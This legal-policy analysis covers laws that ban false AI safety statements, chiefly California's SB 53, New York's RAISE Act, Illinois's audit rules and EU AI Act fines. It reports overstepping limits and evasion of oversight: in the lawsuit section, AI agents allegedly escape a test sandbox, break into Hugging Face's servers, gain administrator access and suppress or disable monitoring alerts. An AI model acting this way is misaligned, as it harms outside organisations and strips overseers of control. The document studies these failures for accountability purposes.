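OpenAI wants developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another company's security controls and expose its confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout development, to prevent models from getting around the developer's own controls. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes both proposals from OpenAI's LinkedIn post. Neither would change the ban, but the monitoring requirement could make it easier to enforce, because logs of what a model did during training would help show whether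 a company had described the episode truthfully.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., November 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, recommends that California improve its capacity to evaluate AI models, make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. The first two recommendations would give the Attorney General more evidence to test a company's claims, but neither would add a duty to correct old statements or a penalty for smaller developers.

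SB 53 has California's Department of Technology recommend updated definitions to the legislature each year, starting by January 2027, which could lead to changes in who is subject to the ban. If legislators lowered the revenue threshold, more companies would become subject to paragraph (B) and to penalties for misleading statements under either paragraph. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that earlier drafts would instead have let the Attorney General redefine which developers the law covers.

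## First attempts to hold an AI developer to its safety statements: the claims against OpenAI in 2026

As of late November 2026, California does not appear to have sued any developer under SB 53, but OpenAI's safety statements drew two serious challenges in the law's first year. In February, a watchdog group accused the company of releasing a model without safeguards that its own framework required. In November, the state's Attorney General sued OpenAI under older, more general laws over its assurances about how it contained and monitored experimental models. All of these claims are still allegations.

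### The Midas Project's complaint

OpenAI publishes its safety commitments in its Preparedness Framework. According to Fortune (2026), the company promises not to release a model rated "high" risk in an area such as cybersecurity until it has put safeguards in place. Since January 2026, SB 53 has legally required large developers to keep such promises.

In early February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software. The system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, describes this as the first launch OpenAI treated as high in cybersecurity, although the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less guarded on social media, calling the model the company's first that "hits" the high level.

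The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, then alleged that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without some of the safeguards that a high rating required. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) described these as measures to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true capabilities.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It had written in the system card that the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. But it conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and said it had intended the passage in the system card to clarify that wording.

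Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before releasing the model. This criticism is fair because a company that waits until release day to explain its promise can choose an interpretation that suits the release.

The group also doubted that the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. This is suggestive at best, since a model can outscore other models and still fall short of a fixed threshold. OpenAI's evidence was also limited. The company relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

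### What SB 53 would make of it

The complaint fits SB 53's duty to follow the framework better than its ban on misleading statements. If a court agreed with the Midas Project's reading of the framework, OpenAI would have broken the duty even if it sincerely read the text differently, because the good-faith exception does not apply to that duty.

A claim under the ban would need a misleading statement, and the best candidate is probably OpenAI's statement in the system card that it was "activating the associated safeguards". On the Midas Project's reading, some of those safeguards were missing. But OpenAI explained its narrower reading in the same system card, so a careful reader could have worked out what it had not done. OpenAI could also argue that its reading was honest and reasonable, which would take the statement outside the ban.

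The dispute also shows that a company allowed to write its own rules could benefit from making them vague. Courts often read an unclear contract term against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks, and a court might hesitate to penalize a developer for breaking an unclear promise. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is", since a company may choose its own plan and change it as needed.

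The Attorney General's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Nolan wrote that penalties could run into millions of dollars, but the cap is $1 million per violation, so the state would have to prove more than one violation to reach that amount.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The case that did reach court began with a test of hacking ability. In a July statement quoted by Common Dreams, OpenAI said it had been running GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on a cybersecurity benchmark. It had made the models less likely to refuse hacking requests, because a test shows little about a model's hacking ability if the model refuses to hack.

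The tests took place in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from the outside world. Agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own, escaped the sandbox. They broke into Hugging Face's servers using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to the Associated Press. The state says the attack lasted about two and a half days, and IBTimes UK reports that about 700 agents allegedly took part.

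With the models' refusals reduced, OpenAI depended on the sandbox and monitoring to keep them from doing harm. Its public assurances about those safeguards therefore mattered more than they would have for an ordinary product test.

The attack also revived the argument over the Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2026) reported on 25 July that Calvin and Johnston thought the models had met the framework's definition of "critical" cyber capability, its highest level. The framework requires OpenAI to put specified safeguards in place before it continues developing such a model. If Calvin and Johnston were right, that requirement applied to a model that the public could not use and outside experts could not test.

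### The assurances the state calls misleading

Bonta filed *People v. OpenAI* in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. It combines an accusation that OpenAI endangered the public with an accusation that OpenAI misled it. The second accusation rests on a contrast between what OpenAI promised and what the state believes happened:

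| What OpenAI assured the public, according to the state | What the state alleges happened instead |
|---|---|
| It ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight | For weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources |
| It monitored its models robustly | It learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later |
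| It tested models in sandboxes strong enough to stop them breaking out | Hundreds of agents broke out in July, and OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing |
| It used appropriate safeguards throughout development | It broke its own internal policies and pressed on despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak |

The left-hand column gives the state's paraphrases of OpenAI's statements, but OpenAI's exact words will matter. Courts often find that no reasonable person would rely on a vague boast, such as a claim to take safety seriously. A claim of "constant oversight" is easier to test, because a court should be able to tell from logs whether anyone was watching. If OpenAI wrote only that it monitored its models, it could point to whatever monitoring it had.

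The timing of OpenAI's statements will also matter. The July escape proves that the sandbox failed then, but not that an earlier description of it was misleading when OpenAI published it. The state's stronger evidence is the alleged warning signs in the preceding weeks. If OpenAI was promising constant oversight after its agents had escaped, the promise was wrong at the time, even if no one at the company had noticed.

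The 80 incidents were losses of control that OpenAI reported, and IBTimes UK points out that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. An agent that disobeys instructions without accessing anyone else's computer might count as a loss of control. Bonta's office described the Hugging Face attack as "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). To show that the assurances were misleading, the state would also need to establish how many losses of control came before them and how serious those losses were.

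Some of the other alleged incidents are serious. The state claims that OpenAI's agents obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face attack, and that swarms of agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. The company and third parties identified many of the attacks on outside systems only after July. This late discovery may help OpenAI show that it did not lie, but it is poor support for a claim of constant oversight.

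Some of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. According to the Associated Press, Bonta cites the company's disclosure in October that its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. He also cites OpenAI research, published a month later, that found more capable models harder to supervise. Neither publication shows what OpenAI knew when it gave its earlier assurances. Other developers may notice that candid research can be cited in a lawsuit, although a company that published nothing would struggle to defend any claim to be transparent.

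### The incomplete answers to the subpoena

Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena later that month, though IBTimes UK dates the subpoena to October. The state claims the company "thwarted" the investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

According to the complaint, OpenAI's answers consisted of some publicly available information, its own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The messages gave only high-level descriptions of selected incidents. The Los Angeles Times reported that Bonta's office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward. This suggests that the office does not expect to learn everything from OpenAI.

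This charge concerns completeness more than truth. The state does not claim in this passage that OpenAI's answers contained false information, and redactions show that something is missing. A company can have lawful grounds to resist a subpoena, for example because the demand is too broad or covers confidential legal advice. When a company withholds material, the usual remedy is a court order to produce it, whereas the NRC can fine a plant for a materially incomplete answer.

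The missing details affect the rest of the case too, because the number, dates and severity of the losses of control would help to show whether OpenAI's assurances were misleading. OpenAI holds most of that information, but now that the case is in court, the state can demand documents and question employees under oath.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit seemed to target one company for a problem all the leading AI laboratories had found. He said the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to do so. It had also published its reports on the attack, notified affected organisations and strengthened safeguards across its research systems.

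The reply partly answers the charge of secrecy, because OpenAI published far more about the attack than SB 53 seems to have required. It is weaker against the charge of deception, because steps taken after July cannot make earlier assurances accurate, and the fact that every laboratory shares a problem does not excuse one for claiming to have it under control. In the published remarks, Pusateri does not address whether the assurances were true when OpenAI gave them, though the company may argue in court that they were.

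The two sides also disagree about whether anyone could have foreseen the attack. OpenAI called it "unprecedented" and a "warning shot", while Bonta calls it "entirely foreseeable". He argues that the company had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and knew that its models behaved unpredictably. Foreseeability matters mostly to whether the testing was reckless, because a company that failed to foresee an attack could still have described its monitoring inaccurately.

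### What the Unfair Competition Law requires

The state's main claim about OpenAI's statements relies on California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. *California AG's Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* notes that legislators wrote the law broadly to cover new forms of deception as well as familiar ones.

California courts treat a practice as "fraudulent" under the UCL if it is likely to deceive members of the public, which is a wider meaning than in ordinary speech. The state does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, knew its statement was false, or actually deceived a particular person. On intent, the UCL is closer to the NRC's accuracy duty than to SB 53, which excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. Unlike the accuracy duty, the UCL does not generally require a company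 to volunteer complete information.

The UCL can also apply to conduct. A practice may be "unfair" even if the company was honest about it, and "unlawful" if it breaks some other law. IBTimes UK reports that the UCL claim covers agents' unauthorised access to other organisations' systems as well as the misleading statements. The state's second claim, public nuisance, concerns harm to a community or a considerable number of people. In it, the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value, so OpenAI could lose on nuisance even if a court found all its statements accurate.

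The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves, so it would need 400 violations by one defendant to match the $1 million that SB 53 allows for one. The total depends heavily on how the court counts. California courts have used different methods, including counting misleading messages and counting the people affected. The table gives the maximum under three methods, with invented numbers of statements and customers:

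| What counts as one violation | Violations | Maximum for one defendant | Maximum for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 20 misleading statements | 20 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Each of 80 losses of control | 80 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Each of 1 million customers who saw a misleading statement | 1,000,000 | $2.5 billion | $5 billion |

A judge can set a lower amount per violation, and would almost certainly do so before reaching billions.

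The court orders the state seeks may matter more than the penalties. They would require OpenAI to adopt monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The state also wants OpenAI to return money or property it acquired through unfair competition and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

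### Why a prosecutor might choose the older law

Bonta's reasons for relying on the UCL can only be inferred from the differences between the two laws. The most important is probably that SB 53's ban covers only statements about catastrophic risk or the developer's framework, a limit the UCL doesn't have. OpenAI could argue that a general assurance about sandboxes concerned neither, especially as nobody has reported that the Hugging Face attack caused deaths or a billion dollars of damage. The UCL also covers statements OpenAI made before SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

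Under the UCL, the state would also not have to argue over good faith, which could otherwise require months of evidence about what OpenAI's managers believed. The state could directly seek an order changing how OpenAI tests its models, whereas SB 53's penalty section provides only for monetary penalties. Judges could also rely on decades of UCL decisions, whereas any SB 53 case would be the first.

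SB 53 would still have advantages for some of the allegations. If the "internal policies" that OpenAI allegedly broke include commitments in its published framework, the state could seek up to $1 million for each breach without showing that anyone was likely to be deceived.

It is unclear whether the state is already using SB 53 indirectly. The complaint's caption cites the UCL and the nuisance statute but not SB 53, and reports on the suit by the Associated Press, the Los Angeles Times and CBS News do not mention SB 53. But since the UCL prohibits "unlawful" practices, the state could cite a breach of SB 53 as one of them without naming SB 53 in the caption. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) describes a 31-page filing that accuses OpenAI of "misleading statements to consumers and the public". This is the language of consumer protection,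 and it does not show whether the state also relies on SB 53.

The case had moved little by 23 November. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported only that Bonta had defended the suit in his weekly newsletter, writing that OpenAI "disregarded red flags".

### Other suits under general laws

Other states have also turned to general consumer laws. In August the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena over the hacking, to find out whether OpenAI had broken the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. Alabama had already joined a coalition of states that demanded OpenAI stop such tests until it could show it could control them.

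Florida had sued in June over a different product, ChatGPT, under its own law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. The state's Attorney General blamed OpenAI's alleged misrepresentations about ChatGPT for harms including suicides and mass shootings. In September the state asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

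Four nonprofit groups brought a private UCL suit in San Francisco on 12 November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They want the court to ban the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best current model (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) makes almost the opposite of Bonta's deception claim. It calls the companies "frank" about the dangers and uses their warnings as evidence against them. The groups argue that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance and violates California's policy of promoting safe frontier AI. Private plaintiffs cannot collect UCL civil penalties, and they can sue only if they have lost money or property. That requirement is probably why the groups claim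 they had to divert resources from other work (Boston 25 News, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). A ban on false statements would do little for them, because they believe what the companies say about the risk and want work on more capable systems to stop.

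## New York, Illinois and outside auditors

New York and Illinois have bans on false safety statements that take effect on 1 January 2027 and are worded almost the same as California's. From 2028 Illinois will also require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, an idea that California's legislators considered and dropped. An auditor could catch a false claim that an attorney general would have no reason to suspect, but the developer chooses the auditor and holds most of the evidence.

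### How New York rewrote its ban

New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. According to *The new frontier*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Governor Kathy Hochul approved it on 19 December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and the amendment became law in March 2026. The amendment, as published by the New York State Senate, repealed the original article of the law and replaced it with a new one.

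The original version, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), forbade large developers to "knowingly make false or materially misleading statements or omissions" in or about the documents the law required. The new ban, in subdivision 4 of the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), drops the words "knowingly" and "omissions". It has the same two parts as California's ban and the same exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

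The original text would have required the Attorney General to show what somebody at the company knew, which is what made the criminal trials over Davis-Besse so slow. The new text drops "knowingly", so a sincere but careless statement can breach the ban, as in California.

Removing "omissions" from New York's ban matters less than it seems. The original ban probably covered only misleading omissions, and the new one still applies to half-truths. A large developer that leaves out its risk assessments or their results would also violate the duty to publish. But New York lost a way to act against a company whose required document omits a subject that readers would expect it to cover but the law doesn't require.

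The amendment also extended the ban to smaller frontier developers and to statements that have nothing to do with a required document. The effect on a large developer's first violation is mixed:

| What the large developer does | Maximum penalty, original version | Maximum penalty, final law |
|---|---|---|
| Knowingly leaves a failed test out of a required document, so that the rest misleads readers | $10 million | $1 million |
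| Misreports a test in a required document because nobody checked the figure | None | $1 million |
| Knowingly lies about catastrophic risk in an interview, without referring to any required document | Probably none | $1 million |
| Knowingly includes a false but trivial detail in a required document | $10 million | None |

The last row follows from the position of the word "materially". In the original, the word applied only to misleading statements, so any knowing falsehood in a required document was a breach, although a judge would have been very unlikely to impose a large penalty for a trivial one.

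The maximum penalty for later violations is now $3 million, down from $30 million in the original. The New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) limits these penalties to large developers, as in California. Only the Attorney General can sue for them. The original would also have let the Attorney General ask a court to order a company to change its conduct, but the new penalty section provides only for monetary penalties. The New York Law Journal (2025) called the stakes "modest".

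The final law dropped two provisions that would have helped the state check developers' claims. One gave the Attorney General access on request to a developer's safety protocol, with redactions only where federal law required them. The other required developers to record the tests they relied on in enough detail for an outsider to repeat them. The final law instead uses California's redaction rules, which only require a developer to keep the unredacted text.

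New York's law kept one advantage over California's. It requires a large developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each required topic, whereas California's requires only a description of how the company "approaches" each one. A detailed promise is easier to compare with what the company did, so a false claim of compliance should be easier to prove. How much easier depends on whether New York enforces the "in detail" requirement against companies that write vaguely.

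### The office that receives the filings

Developers will report to an office in New York's Department of Financial Services. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422*, they have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of risks from internal use, as in California. The office may pass these documents to other authorities and must consider sending them to the Attorney General.

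A company that learns more after reporting an incident "may file an amended report" but doesn't have to. Suppose a developer reports on Tuesday that one agent escaped its test environment, and its engineers discover on Friday that forty did. If Tuesday's report was honest and reasonable, the company has not breached the ban, and the reporting section does not require it to send the correct number.

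The office could close that gap itself. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) authorises it to make rules and consider further reporting requirements, including information after an incident and copies of companies' frameworks. A rule requiring follow-up reports would bring New York closer to an accuracy duty without changing the ban.

New York already has a small duty of that kind for a different document. Large developers must file a disclosure statement listing their owners, addresses and contacts, and must renew it every two years or whenever the information materially changes. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), if a company submits false information, the office may, after a hearing, fine it $1,000 for each day it fails to correct the error. The section makes no exception for good faith, and it lets the office decide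 what information the statement must contain. If the office asked for facts about safety, the duty to correct might cover those too, though a company would probably argue that legislators meant the statement only to identify developers.

These sections give the office no inspectors and no right to search a company's files. But the RAISE Act's duties add to those in existing law, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026), so New York's Attorney General could still sue over safety statements under an older consumer statute, as California's did against OpenAI.

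### Illinois adds an audit

Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. Section 10(f) contains the same ban and exception as New York's law. The maximum penalties are also the same, and smaller developers are again exempt from them.

The Illinois ban on misstating compliance takes effect a year before some related duties, including large developers' duty to publish a framework, which begins in January 2028. The Act defines a framework broadly, as a company's documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. A developer that misdescribes in 2027 how it follows its California framework could therefore breach Illinois law.

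| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Maximum penalty for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum for each later violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |

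A false claim on a company's website reaches readers in all three states. If each state sued over it as one violation and won, the company could owe up to $3 million the first time and $7 million the second. Even these combined penalties are small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, but three attorneys general are more likely than one to notice a false claim.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls the audit requirement the most significant difference between Illinois and the other two states. The requirement begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor must examine compliance with all of section 10, which contains the ban as well as the duties to publish a framework and transparency reports. The auditor must therefore check whether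 the company has misled people, in principle including in interviews and blog posts.

### What the auditor sees and reports

The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it published under the Act. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking.

This access would help expose a developer that falsely claims an outside test took place. Someone reading the claim cannot tell that the test was skipped, but an auditor can ask to see the evaluators' report.

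A selective account is harder to catch, because the auditor has to find out that the unpublished tests took place. Computer logs might show them, but the Act does not require developers to record every test. It also gives auditors no express right to interview staff or run the model. An auditor could argue that access to the model is "reasonably necessary", but the developer could reply that a model is not "materials".

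The auditor's signed report must cover:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with section 10, with a description and explanation of any material deviations
- the developer's internal controls, including which senior staff are responsible and whether they have enough authority
- how the auditor worked, the kind of information it reviewed and any conflicts of interest

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. Neither office has a right to the unredacted report. However, the Act exempts any unredacted reports the state holds from public records requests, so legislators seem to have expected the state to obtain them sometimes, perhaps through a lawsuit.

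The audit also affects the good-faith exception. A company that repeats a claim after an auditor has told it the claim is false will struggle to argue that it spoke in good faith. The Act does not order the company to withdraw the original claim, but the published report may correct it in practice.

How much the public should trust the audits will depend on the auditors' independence. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not tie payment to the result. But the company still selects and pays the auditor, so an auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, and the test of "substantial" compliance leaves room for leniency. Auditors also need experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, many of whom work for the developers.

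### Is it illegal to mislead an auditor?

The Illinois Act has no clause about lying to an auditor, but its general ban covers most such lies. Like California's, the ban applies to what a developer tells anyone, including an auditor, about catastrophic risk or about following its framework. A manager who tells the auditor that all the promised tests took place, knowing that one did not, has probably put the company in breach.

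A developer that hides a document from its auditor is harder to penalise. It has breached its duty to give access, but the penalty section does not list that breach. The section does penalise a developer that "fails to have a third party perform an independent audit" as the Act requires. The Attorney General could argue that an audit without the key documents doesn't qualify. A court might agree if the developer had withheld nearly everything, but might not if it had withheld one memo.

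The ban doesn't cover false statements on other subjects, such as the size of the safety team, unless they bear on risk or the framework. It doesn't bind the auditor either, so an auditor that certifies compliance without checking faces no penalty under the Act. But a developer that publishes a misleading summary of the audit could face one, because the summary is the developer's own statement.

Auditors' employees may be able to expose such problems. The Act also amends the state's Whistleblower Act to bar employers from retaliating against employees who report violations of the AI law in good faith. The amendment is not limited to AI companies, so it appears to protect an audit firm's employee who reports a client. California's SB 53 does not give outside specialists this protection.

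### California's rules for auditors

California passed two laws about auditors in September 2026, but neither requires a developer to hire one to check its safety claims. The first, AB 1405, regulates auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From 2029, anyone who sells or carries out an audit of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law must first join a public register. This seems to cover audits that developers commission voluntarily to check their compliance with SB 53.

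AB 1405 does not expressly forbid false statements by auditors or to them, but some of its duties have a similar effect. The auditor must sign a statement that the audit followed the law's requirements. The auditor must also describe what it did not assess and any material gaps in its evidence or access. An auditor who certified a company's tests without mentioning that the company had refused to hand over the results would break that rule, even if every sentence in the report was true. This comes close to a duty to be complete, and it could reveal that a developer did not cooperate.

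The state agency that keeps the register may remove an auditor that breaks the rules, after giving it a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. The agency may also refer the case to the Attorney General. Accountants can follow their own professional standards instead of some of the rules, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. Auditors must update their register entries within 90 days of a change that materially affects an entry's accuracy or completeness.

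AB 1405 sets no penalty for the company under audit. California would have to rely on SB 53's ban on false and misleading statements, which covers statements to an auditor in the same way as the Illinois ban.

The second law, SB 813, requires a state agency to start selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations" by January 2028. These are private bodies with expertise in assessing AI risks. The official summary in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes working groups, criteria and annual reports, and does not mention false statements. Under an early version, if one of these bodies had certified a model, a court hearing a claim for injury or damage would have presumed that the model's developer had taken reasonable care. That presumption would have given developers more reason to mislead the bodies, but it does not appear in the summary of the final law.

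### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress could replace all of these laws but has been deadlocked over whether to do so. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI. It also identifies signs of a consensus around published safety frameworks, and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three enacted laws.

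In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that Congress write the California, New York and Illinois rules into federal law and then bar the states from regulating separately. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's bipartisan draft bill, the Great American AI Act, appeared the same week. All three state laws ban false statements, so a federal law that copied them faithfully would too. A looser version might keep the duty to publish but drop the ban. It is unclear whether the Obernolte–Trahan draft would include a ban or an accuracy duty.

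Developers have a reasonable case for a single federal law. Courts in three states could interpret the same words differently, and a company would have to write its statements to meet the strictest interpretation. But unless Congress let the states enforce the federal law, it would also remove two of the attorneys general who can now act when the third does not.

Without a new ban, federal prosecutors could still use the general false-statements law, as they did in the Davis-Besse case. But that law does not cover careless statements or, normally, false claims in press releases. A federal regime that relied on it would therefore cover less than the state bans.

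Illinois law already requires the state's emergency management agency to designate any federal rules that are at least as strict on incident reports and audits, and a developer may then comply with those instead. The federal rules do not have to ban false statements to qualify. A developer could argue that by following them it satisfies the whole Illinois Act, including the ban. The state could answer that the Act excuses a developer only "to the extent" that it meets the federal standard, so the ban would still apply if the federal rules had no equivalent. New York avoids this problem because its version of the option applies only to incident reports.

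A federal override could also affect older laws, depending on its wording. If Congress displaced only state rules written specifically for AI, attorneys general could still sue under general consumer statutes. A broader override could block those suits too.

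## The EU AI Act's fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information

The European Union's AI Act fines companies that give officials "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", but it has no general ban on misleading the public about safety. Because it covers incomplete information, it is closer to the NRC's accuracy duty than the bans in California, New York and Illinois are.

The phrase "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" appears in two of the Act's main penalty provisions. Article 99(5) covers answers to national authorities and to notified bodies, the private organisations that certify products. Article 101(1)(b) covers what makers of general-purpose AI models tell the European Commission, so it matters more to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

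Under *Article 101* of the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine a model provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The provider must have acted "intentionally or negligently". The same maximum applies if it ignores a request for information, refuses access to a model or breaks its other duties under the Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* gives a lower maximum of 1 per cent or €7.5 million for failures to comply with information requests, but Article 101 does not include this lower maximum.

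The lower figures come from Article 99(5). The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces an older version of that article, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, written after the EU amended the Act in July 2026, gives the same amounts. The amendments also did not change Article 101, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law.

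The amendments gave the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, direct supervision of some AI systems, including those a company builds on its own model. Under ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75c AI Act Non-compliance, fines and periodic penalty payments*, false answers about these systems carry the lower fines. A company could owe up to 3 per cent of turnover for a false answer about its model, but only up to 1 per cent for a false answer about a chatbot it built on that model.

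The two provisions give these answers to the nine questions:

| Question | Article 99(5) | Article 101(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Companies and individuals who answer a request | Providers of general-purpose AI models, whatever their size |
| Who must receive the information? | A national authority or notified body | The Commission |
| What must the information be about? | Whatever the request covers | Whatever the request covers, and possibly information nobody requested |
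| Do omissions count? | Yes | Yes |
| Must the error be material? | Not expressly | Not expressly |
| What state of mind does a breach require? | None stated | Intent or negligence |
| Is there a good-faith defence? | None stated | None stated, but a careful mistake is not negligent |
| Must the speaker correct earlier information? | Not expressly | Not expressly |
| Who enforces it, and what is the maximum fine for a company? | National authorities or courts; €7.5 million or 1 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher | The Commission; €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher |

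Without a materiality test, even a wrong date could count as incorrect information. The Commission can still ignore trivial errors, because Article 101 allows fines without requiring them. It must also keep any fine proportionate to the nature, gravity and duration of the breach.

A fine under Article 99(5) may require proof of at least negligence, although the wording suggests otherwise. Article 99 tells authorities to consider intent and negligence when they set a fine, which implies that they could also fine an innocent mistake. But the EU's data protection law has a similar instruction. In a 2023 case about the property company Deutsche Wohnen, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that a fine under that law requires at least negligence. The court could interpret the AI Act in the same way.

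### How an Article 91 request works

Article 91 lets the Commission demand information from a model provider. In the earlier example, a developer ran ten tests of whether its model can help a novice make a dangerous virus, and got one alarming result. The Commission could use this power to ask what the tests found.

The European Commission would probably start by talking to the provider. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it calls technical discussions with providers its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where discussion is not enough. However, it does not have to hold discussions before using those powers.

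The European Commission's *Article 91* sets out what happens next:

1. The Commission sends a written request. It can ask for the documents that the Act requires the provider to draw up, or for anything else it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
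2. The provider answers through the people legally authorised to represent it, or through its own representative. Its lawyers may send the answer, but the provider remains "fully responsible" if the answer is wrong.
3. The Commission checks the answer, and can ask more questions or order the provider to give it access to the model.

The wording of the request determines what a complete answer contains. If the Commission asks for "the results of all tests", an answer with nine results is incomplete. If it asks only for the results the developer relied on when releasing the model, the developer might argue that nine are enough. The developer would still risk a fine for a misleading answer if it presented the nine as the full set.

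If the European Commission believes it has received a false answer, it must send the provider its preliminary findings before imposing a fine. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, gives the provider at least 21 days to reply. The provider can see the documents behind the findings, apart from confidential passages. Its reply must be "correct, complete and not misleading". If the Commission then imposes a fine, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

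The Commission normally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Another information request restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends before the court. The Commission can also reopen a case it closed on the basis of false information.

The Commission could repeat the virus tests if it had access to the model. It can demand the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and can ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have. But repeating the tests would not prove that the developer had hidden a result. The Commission would need the developer's records or a witness to prove that.

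It has no express power to search a model provider's offices for those records. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office* lets officials enter business premises and copy files when they investigate AI systems under the AI Office's supervision. That power covers only premises in the EU, and much of the evidence about the most advanced models is probably in California.

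### Reports that nobody requested

The Commission also receives a great deal of information that it hasn't requested under Article 91. Much of it comes through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of rules that providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Providers of the most capable models who sign the code's safety chapter send the AI Office a report on each new model, normally by the time they release it. The report describes the model's risks, the tests and safeguards, and why the provider considers the release acceptable.

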